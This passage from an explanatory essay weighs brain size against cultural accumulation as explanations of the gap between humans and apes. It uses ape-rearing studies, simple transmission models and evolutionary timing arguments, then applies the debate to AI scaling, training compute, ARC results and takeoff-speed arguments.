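The primatologist Frans de Waal objected in the Los Angeles Times that humans had tested both the children and the apes, so only the children were tested by their own species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that the tester's species mattered. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness did not predict their social scores.

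But an ape can be comfortable with people and still have little experience of their gestures. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, point out that the children had grown up in homes where people constantly pointed at things and handed them over. Most apes in such studies had not grown up this way, and they took the tests behind bars or mesh. In an earlier study by Tomasello's team, children were better than apes at finding an object that someone pointed to. The difference disappeared when Leavens compared the children with only the two apes that people had raised, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika.

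The earlier result came from only two animals, but a later test gave a similar one. In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues gave social and physical tasks to apes raised in close communication with people. These apes did better than apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories, especially at communication, and about as well as the children in Herrmann's study. A good part of the social gap between apes and children therefore seems to come from upbringing. This weakens the claim that the gap is innate, but supports the broader idea that culture makes individuals more capable.

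### How better copying can turn stagnation into growth

Apes learn from one another. Tomasello (2018) recalls that his team once concluded that chimpanzees copy only the result of an action while children copy the action itself, but had to soften this claim after later research. If apes can copy to some extent, the cultural account has to explain why their knowledge does not accumulate.

Suppose a group has *K* skills. Each generation passes on a fraction *f* of them, invents *c* skills from scratch, and creates *gK* more by improving or combining existing ones. The next generation then has

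*K*′ = (*f* + *g*)*K* + *c*

If *f* + *g* is less than 1, the number of skills levels off at *c*/(1 − *f* − *g*), where losses equal gains. If *f* + *g* is more than 1, it keeps growing. For example, let a group start with no skills, invent five from scratch in each generation, and create four more for every 100 it already has:

| Generations | Skills if 95% are passed on | Skills if 97% are passed on |
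|---|---|---|
| 50 | 197 | 322 |
| 100 | 317 | 852 |
| 500 | 497 | about 72,000 |

A group that passes on 95 percent of its skills can never have more than 500 skills, while a group that passes on 97 percent accumulates skills without limit. Raising *g* from 4 to 6 percent would also remove the limit, but doubling *c* would only raise it to 1,000.

Lewis and Laland reached a similar conclusion in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build up of cumulative culture* (2012). In their model, which assumes no major change in the brain, small improvements in copying were enough to start accumulation, and inventing skills from scratch hardly mattered. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (2008), Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues give creativity a larger role, because copying alone cannot produce exponential growth. The simple equation is consistent with both results. A group cannot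 pass on more than 100 percent of its skills, so exponential growth requires *g*, and *c* has no effect on the threshold.

Henrich's own model, which he published in 2004, adds the size of the group. Andersson (2016) explains its central idea, which is that people copy imperfectly and their creativity has to make up for the losses. Suppose everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread of *β*, so the best of *N* learners may surpass the original. On average, the highest level of skill changes in each generation by

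Δ*z* = *β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*

Skill improves only if *N* is greater than *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is seven times *β*, the group needs about 616 learners. If better copying lowers *α* to six times *β*, it needs only 227.

Laboratory experiments support parts of these models. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which chains of people passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, baskets and other objects. The designs were more likely to improve when people could teach or talk to one another, and in larger or partly connected groups. People did not need to understand why a design worked. But all the participants had human brains, so the experiments cannot show how far apes are from the threshold. Evidence from real societies is mixed. Mark Collard and colleagues found that environmental risk predicted the complexity of hunter-gatherers'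 tools better than population size did.

### The delay between large brains and complex technology

*Homo sapiens* began farming roughly 12,000 years ago, after about 95 percent of its history had passed, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Since the average brain did not get larger over this period, extra neurons cannot explain why technology advanced so late.

The threshold model could explain part of the delay. If knowledge grew by 0.1 percent per generation, it would take 693 generations, or about 17,000 years, to double. A species could pass the threshold and seem not to progress for a long time. Small groups could also fall back below the threshold. Live Science's *'Sim' Culture* notes that the archaeological record shows large-scale losses of culture as well as an accelerating increase in the number of tools.

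Some archaeologists, including Richard Klein, instead propose that modern humans became capable of more complex thought. Fogarty et al. (2017) describe the objection that signs of modern behaviour appear only sporadically in Middle Stone Age Africa before becoming more stable in later Eurasia. If a mutation had caused the behaviour and then spread to everyone, the pattern would probably be steadier. Changes in population size or contact between groups fit the patchy record better, although some gaps may exist only because wood, hide and fibre decay.

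A recent mutation is an even less likely explanation for farming. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began to farm independently within several thousand years of one another, and some of their ancestors had been separated for tens of thousands of years. Whatever ability farming required must have been much older than farming itself. The end of the last ice age, which made the climate warmer and more stable, is a more plausible trigger.

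Complex technology appeared long after human-sized brains did, which is strong evidence that a brain of that size is not enough to produce it. The delay is weaker evidence about the gap between humans and apes, because people 100,000 years ago already used fire and made tools that no ape makes.

### Whether culture competes with neuron number

Herculano-Houzel agrees that the number of neurons is not enough. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Why 16 billion cortical neurons are not enough*, she argues that even the human cortex would not be enough if every generation had to rediscover everything. Neurons provide capabilities, and people turn these into abilities through learning and practice. She notes that she has a doctorate in neuroscience but would not know how to make a pen or paper.

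In *The human advantage*, Herculano-Houzel (2016) presents technology and its transmission as consequences of having so many cortical neurons, which cooking had made possible by providing more energy. In the essay, however, she counts cutting and pounding as cooking, and says that ancestors with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's made the first stone tools some three million years ago. This wider definition avoids the problem that fire seems to have come too late to explain the first large increase in neurons. But it also means that a technology, which our ancestors probably learned from one another, helped supply the energy for the extra neurons.

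Henrich and Muthukrishna think natural selection favoured the extra neurons because they helped people learn from others and pass knowledge on. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated how this could happen in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018). In their model, a larger brain in itself reduces survival, but it can hold more useful knowledge, which improves survival. When individuals copy accurately enough, knowledge accumulates and favours larger brains, which allow still more knowledge to accumulate. This feedback occurs only under narrow conditions. Because the model assumes that brain size limits knowledge, it cannot test whether culture depends on large brains, but it shows how the two could have grown together.

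Apes raised by humans provide a more direct test, because they grow up in a human environment without a human brain. In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to nearly as many spoken phrases as he did, but never spoke. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes trained another chimpanzee, Viki, for years, but she learned to say only about four words. Speech is an unfair test because apes have poor control of their voices. However, the bonobo that used a keyboard did not need to speak, and it still fell far behind the child with similar training.

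Exposure to human culture therefore gives apes only part of human ability. Humans can also create some culture when they inherit little of it. From the late 1970s, deaf children with no shared sign language met at new schools in Nicaragua and created one, and younger pupils made its grammar more systematic. These children did not start from nothing, since they lived among people with a rich culture, but no group of apes is known to have created a language under any conditions.

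If ability requires both a human brain and human culture, asking how much each contributes may have no single answer. Suppose people could score ability as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Little inherited knowledge | Human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Ape brain | 10 | 15 |
| Human brain | 15 | 100 |

The gap between a wild ape and a modern person is 90 points. Whichever is added first, the human brain or culture, contributes 5 points, and the other contributes 85. Culture therefore accounts for 6 percent of the gap if it is added first and 94 percent if it is added second.

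### How the gap began and why it is now so large

Whatever first made humans different from apes may not be the main reason the difference is now so large. In the example with copying rates of 95 and 97 percent, the group with the higher rate has less than three times as many skills as the other after 100 generations, and about 145 times as many after 500. The two percentage points explain why only that group kept gaining skills, but most of the final gap comes from the time that knowledge had to accumulate.

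The first difference was probably biological, since apes and children develop differently even in the same home. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists several changes that could have improved copying early on, including language, shared attention, an understanding of other minds and greater tolerance of others. Enquist and colleagues suggest that greater individual creativity came first, because learning from others is useful only when they know something worth learning. A longer childhood or a better memory could also have helped. Cantlon and Piantadosi think their theory of greater information capacity is compatible with cultural accounts that begin with better learning and memory.

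Some of these changes are increases in quantity, but others might have required new wiring, so the cultural account does not settle whether the human brain has a new architecture. It does leave less for the biological change to explain. More neurons might have been enough to start cultural accumulation without directly producing most of what modern people can do. The third premise would then correctly explain how the gap began, but not most of its present size. However, even if a small biological change could have been enough, the actual change may have been larger. Culture alone cannot explain the child's large lead over the bonobo by the age of two.

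## What the argument implies for artificial intelligence

According to the fifth premise, an artificial system with a workable design may reach general intelligence by scale, meaning more units and more training. Most people who apply the argument to machines have artificial neural networks in mind. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Language models, for example, learn mainly by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of text.

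### The design that evolution enlarged

*Scaling Hypothesis* compares large neural networks directly with human brains. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once developers find an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger versions, much as the human brain looks like a larger version of other primate brains. The essay attributes a weaker form to the AI company DeepMind, as of 2020, in which developers have to invent and refine many separate modules, each of which can then grow. In both forms, developers have to find a scalable design before scale can help.

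Evolution had found a very good brain design long before the human line began. The last ancestor that humans shared with chimpanzees already had a layered cortex, a cerebellum and instincts that guided what it learned, and natural selection had been refining nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. The growth of the hominin brain is therefore evidence that this design could triple in size and become more capable, but not that any particular artificial network is designed equally well. Even mammalian brains differ in how well they scale, since the mass per neuron rises steeply in larger rodent brains but hardly changes in larger primate brains.

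In a set of slides, the researcher Carl Shulman considers why octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, although their last common ancestor resembled a flatworm. Human-level intelligence might evolve easily from such an ancestor, or the step from clever animals to humans might be very hard. The ancestor might also, by luck, have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Octopuses, crows, elephants and humans would all have inherited that design, so we could not tell how rare it was from the number of clever animals on Earth.

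Shulman and Bostrom (2012) suggest in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that if nervous systems evolve easily but few kinds can evolve into human-level brains, the first kind to appear on a planet may fill every niche and keep better kinds from evolving. Engineers could also get stuck with a poor design, although they can abandon it more easily than evolution can.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues from the shared design that engineers who could build the equivalent of a chimpanzee brain should also be able to reach human intelligence, which he compares to the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because natural selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch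 than to get from there to us.

But his reasoning applies only to engineers who have built something like an ape's mind. He acknowledges that a program may match an earlier hominin on many tasks by other means, as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do. Language models did not follow the order of evolution either. They were writing essays when no robot could move through a forest and find food as a chimpanzee does. Their developers had reproduced some distinctly human abilities without the older ones that apes share, so the short evolutionary distance from ape to human was a poor guide to how much work remained.

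### What the growth of the brain reveals about its design

Yudkowsky wants to know how much extra ability a mind gains from extra resources, because this would affect how quickly an AI could improve itself. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is weak evidence of the value of size, since most of it was "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning it came from better ways of processing information. He argues that if an *Australopithecus* brain had only needed to quadruple in size to become a human brain, humans would have evolved much sooner, because organ size can change quickly.

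He also argues that hominin brains grew partly because their design improved. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If further thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, but hominin brains grew. Similarly, economists have found that more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light.

A simple model shows what this argument establishes. Let *n* be the size of the brain, *a* the efficiency of its algorithms, *b* the value of thinking to the animal and *c* the cost of each unit of brain. If the benefit grows with the square root of the work done, the net benefit is

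2*b*√(*an*) − *cn*

and it is greatest when

*n* = *ab*²/*c*²

Algorithms three times as efficient would triple the best size for the brain. A 73 percent rise in the value of thinking (*b*) or a 42 percent fall in the burden of supporting brain tissue (*c*) would have the same effect without any change in the algorithms. A richer diet would have lowered the burden, and a group with more knowledge to pass on would have raised the value. If the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the work done, the best size is *b*/*c*, and better algorithms don't change it.

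So the growth of the brain is good evidence that extra brain tissue was worth the extra food it required, but weak evidence that better algorithms were the reason. The need for more food could also explain why a change as simple as enlargement took hominins millions of years.

Yudkowsky agrees that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, and he explains this in a way that fits his view. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, then A has to become common before selection can favour B. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. For a 3 percent advantage in a population of half a million, this is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. At that pace, 270 to 320 changes that each depend on the one before could have spread since the split from chimpanzees.

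This limit makes a complex new organ unlikely, but a few hundred successive changes could still alter the brain's algorithms a great deal without changing its visible anatomy. The true number of changes would be lower, because each new mutation of this kind has only about a 6 percent chance of spreading and may have to occur more than once before it spreads. The resemblance between human and ape brains is therefore compatible with both views.

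### What natural selection was rewarding

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's explanation of why humans pulled so far ahead of other apes. He points out that selection on chimpanzees had little to do with technology, science or the accumulation of culture. There could therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but that selection would not have favored. For example, a chimpanzee born with a talent for learning words would gain little from it in a group where nobody talks. Once hominins had some culture, such changes became useful, and evolution made them quickly.

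*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) discusses how suddenly AI will transform the world. Christiano expects that before anyone builds a very capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. Others expect a sudden jump. A passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* presents the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which are closely related species, as a light hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists human evolution among the proposed reasons to expect a jump, but notes that large jumps are rare in the history of technology.

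According to *Changing selection pressures argument*, a page about Christiano's reply, AI should progress more smoothly because its developers will always be trying to improve abilities such as scientific research. They would adopt each useful change as it became available, so no large store of easy improvements would build up.

*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make* treats the existence of simple changes as obvious, since humans did evolve, and focuses on whether developers would overlook them. Developers have overlooked some simple changes to AI systems. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the share that a language model solved rose from 18 to 79 percent with no change to the network. The model's training had mostly rewarded it for predicting text, which is related to solving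 problems but not the same. Developers later began to reward models for correct solutions, so the pressures on AI systems have changed too.

Christiano's point also affects how much of the human lead one can attribute to brain size. A 400-gram brain could probably be better at learning culture than a wild chimpanzee's, because chimpanzees were never selected for that ability. Suppose a wild chimpanzee scores 10 for such learning, an ape-sized brain adapted for culture would score 60, and a human scores 100. Then size would account for only 40 of the 90 points between chimpanzees and humans. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true score for the adapted ape-sized brain. The closest thing to a test is *Homo floresiensis*, a member of the human lineage with an ape-sized brain.

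*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that culture gave humans a source of improvement that evolution had hardly used, because they could inherit knowledge as well as genes. A language model starts with much of that knowledge, having trained on what people have written, and its developers can copy its parameters without error. AI therefore cannot repeat the jump that humans made when their culture began to accumulate. A different jump might still come if AI systems began to add to human knowledge much faster than people do.

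### Luck that observers cannot see

Some philosophers and engineers, including David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, skilled engineers probably can too. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent beings would find that they had evolved, however unlikely that was. Even if only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced intelligence, everyone who thought about the question would be living on such a planet.

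Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a fair coin is flipped, and heads produces ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, while tails produces a thousand in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If you treat yourself as a random sample from the people who exist, your chance of being in one of those rooms was 100 percent after heads and 1 percent after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. But some philosophers add that your existence is evidence for tails, which produces a hundred times as many people. On their view, the two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

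If we treat our own existence as evidence, it strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. Otherwise, human existence alone is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, and we have to rely on other facts. For example, the intelligence of crows and octopuses suggests that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to tool use and good memory, unless it needed that luck to produce their shared ancestor.

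The timing of steps in human evolution also offers evidence about whether they were hard. If many people try to pick five locks within an hour, and some of the locks normally take much longer than that, most people will fail. If we hear only from those who succeed, the hard locks will all seem to have taken about the same time, because anyone who needed longer on one of them failed. Likewise, if human evolution included several steps that would normally take longer than the Earth remains habitable, those steps should be spread out over the Earth's history.

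Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees. The calculation is short. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last has just happened. In this model, each of the other six could have fallen anywhere in the Earth's 4.5 billion years with equal probability. The chance that at least one fell within the past 6 million years is

1 − (1 − 6/4,500)⁶ ≈ 0.8 percent

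Yudkowsky thinks that even one hard step is implausible in the short time since apes appeared. If seven hard steps were spread over the roughly 5.6 billion years that Earth is habitable, the typical interval would be about 700 million years. Apes have existed for only a small fraction of that, so a step that could begin only once there were apes would have had to happen unusually fast.

The small number of genetic changes supports the view that the change from ape to human was fairly easy for evolution. Any difficult steps may have come earlier, in the evolution of the cells, nervous systems and brains that apes inherited. Engineers building artificial intelligence do not need to reinvent cells. But if evolution needed luck to design early nervous systems, understanding the change from ape to human would not help engineers with the hardest part of their work.

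### Neurons, parameters and computing power

There are no common units for comparing a neural network with a brain. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) makes a typical comparison. It estimates that the two main language areas of the human cortex have 400 to 700 million neurons and counts each neuron as 1,000 parameters, for a total of 400 to 700 billion parameters. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion parameters, so by this measure it should have had roughly human ability with language.

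The answer depends almost entirely on how we convert neurons to parameters. If each neuron had 7,000 synapses, like those in the upper layers of a mouse's cortex, and each synapse counted as one parameter, the same areas would have 2.8 to 4.9 trillion parameters. It is also unclear whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, because synapses strengthen and weaken from moment to moment and dendrites can perform operations of their own. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single simulated pyramidal neuron.

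The number of parameters is a poor measure even among artificial networks. The computing needed to train a typical language model is approximately

*C* = 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in its training text. In 2022, DeepMind compared its model Gopher with a new one called Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The smaller model did better on most tests.

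Estimating how much computing power is equivalent to a brain is harder still. Shulman and Bostrom report that a very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second and a more realistic one takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together need up to 1,000 times less than the simple one. The estimates per neuron therefore range from about 1 operation per second to about 10 billion. For 86 billion neurons, the total is between 10¹¹ and 10²¹ operations per second, which is too wide a range to determine whether a given computer is as powerful as a brain.

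Comparing brains with other brains, and AI models with other AI models, is safer than comparing brains with AI models because it requires no conversion. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described humans as primates with larger brains, longer childhoods and better things to learn, much as a stronger AI has a larger network and more training. He thought most animals do not evolve this way because many die too young to benefit from years of learning.

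If humans have about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and learn for twice as long, the product of neurons and learning time is five times as large in humans. *Scaling Hypothesis* uses a formula in which a language model's prediction error is proportional to *C*^(−0.048), where *C* is the amount of computing. Nothing in this formula resembles the leap from ape to human, since five times the computing reduces the error by only about 7 percent and a thousand times reduces it by 28 percent.

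According to the essay, the last small reductions in error are the most valuable. A language model that confuses "he" and "she" loses very little accuracy, because such mistakes affect few letters, but avoiding them requires keeping track of who is who. Chimpanzees likewise manage most everyday activities about as well as humans do, and a larger brain may matter mainly for rare and difficult decisions. This could explain how a modest increase in scale produces a large difference in ability, but no one can yet calculate the ability from the error. The figure of 0.048 also describes only one kind of network learning from text, and a brain may improve faster or more slowly as it grows.

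Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used another ratio, brain mass to body mass, in a talk in December 2024. His chart plotted the two on logarithmic scales, where hominins follow a steeper line than other mammals. He expected the supply of new training text to run out, and he took the steeper line as a precedent for finding a different kind of scaling in AI.

The steep line is real, but it concerns bodies. If hominin bodies grew from about 40 to 60 kg while brain volume rose from 446 to 1,330 ml, the slope is

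ln(1,330/446) / ln(60/40) ≈ 2.7

compared with about 0.67 for mammals in general. So hominins put much more of their growth into the brain. But a body is not to a brain what computing is to a network, and the slope does not show that each gram of brain became more useful. When researchers compare brain mass with neurons instead, humans stay close to the ordinary primate rule. Sutskever's chart illustrates that a long-standing trend can change, without showing what would change it in AI.

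### Where recent progress in AI came from

OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 in August 2025. The following month, the research group Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable in most respects. Epoch thought OpenAI had probably started with a smaller model and put more effort into a later stage of training, in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. Epoch also expected the amount of computation used for training to start growing again.

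OpenAI has not published the figures, but if the estimate is right, this improvement did not come from more total training. Scale may still matter, because both models used far more computing than GPT-3, their 2020 predecessor.

Better methods have contributed for much longer. In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of better methods has the same effect as using 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times as much computing. They also found that growth in computing had contributed even more to progress over the period, which counts against Yudkowsky's 2013 remark that the story of AI had mostly been about software and not hardware.

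The two causes are hard to separate, because some designs make better use of scale than others. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations from those years in small networks and could account for only a small part of the gain. Much of the rest seemed to appear only in large networks, especially from the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew as both got larger. *Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that older designs would probably have worked too, with more computing. But if the transformer's advantage keeps growing with size, the extra computing could soon become unaffordable.

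Unfamiliar tasks test a model's general ability better than familiar ones. In François Chollet's ARC puzzles, published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that connects them. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and the much more advanced GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 76 percent within the contest's spending limit and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing. Later models have scored higher.

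Years of larger networks and more text had thus achieved little on these puzzles before a change of method greatly improved the results. The test was an imperfect measure of novelty, because o3 had trained on some of the public ARC puzzles. The new method also depends on another kind of scale, because it uses much more computing for each answer. This is neither more units nor more training, so the fifth premise is too narrow a description of how AI has advanced.

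Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become, because text contains too little information about the physical world. He has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much as the text that trains a large language model. He proposes instead a system that learns from video and other sensory input to predict what will happen in general terms, not in every detail.

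Human evolution offers LeCun only limited support. A young chimpanzee takes in a similar amount of visual information but does not develop human-level intelligence, while people born blind do. Rich visual experience is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for human abilities, though all these learners have bodies and can act on the world. LeCun could still be right about machines, because they inherit none of an ape's understanding of objects and space.

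The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that the cortex runs a general learning algorithm that current AI lacks and nobody has worked out. He expects that a machine using it would need much less computing than language models do. This is somewhat plausible because language models train on far more text than children encounter. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 150,000 times as many. Part of the difference may come from what children see and do, and from their evolved, innate abilities.

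Chimpanzees also have a cortex, and it presumably learns in much the same way. So even if Byrnes is right, the algorithm alone would not produce human abilities, and human ancestors would still have needed more neurons, better wiring or a culture to learn from. His view fits the first four premises well. Unlike those who expect today's networks to succeed by being scaled up, he doubts that they have the workable design the fifth premise requires.

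### What machines unlike brains can show

If a machine without a cortex has some ability, a cortex is not necessary for that ability. Birds already provide such evidence, and *Neurons And Intelligence* takes them as a sign that high intelligence can arise in brains built very differently from ours. Language models extend the point to abilities that no bird has, including grammar and many kinds of reasoning. They have no layers of living neurons and no childhood, so neither is necessary for writing correct sentences or solving a mathematical problem.

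When machines come to share an ability with us, this supports the fourth premise, that general intelligence needs no specially human architecture, for that ability. It does not show how humans acquired the ability. Similarly, aeroplanes fly without feathers, but birds may still have needed feathers to begin flying.

Language models differ from apes in more than size. A transformer has direct access to every earlier token, up to a limit, and receives information about each token's position. If Ghirlanda and colleagues are right, other animals lack this kind of exact memory for order. Transformers can also relate any word to any other, which may help them keep track of who did what to whom. The success of these networks is therefore compatible with both the theory that greater capacity was enough for humans and the theory that humans needed a new mental operation, since the networks' designers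 may have built that operation in from the start.

Training on human writing complicates the comparison further. Language models learn grammar from billions of sentences written by people who already had it. Their success shows that a general learner can acquire language from such examples, but the first humans to speak had no examples. The deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language were closer to that situation than any language model is.

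A better comparison would be a system that developed human-like abilities without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for chess and Go in 2017, when it learned to play better than any person by playing only against itself. But both games have fixed rules and a clear result, which always showed whether the program's play had succeeded. Researchers might test whether scale could have produced language in an ape by placing many artificial learners in a shared world, giving them no human text and varying only their size. If large learners invented a language with grammar and small ones did not, that would be direct evidence for the strong reading in at least one design, though it would not show whether greater size would have the same effect on an ape's brain.
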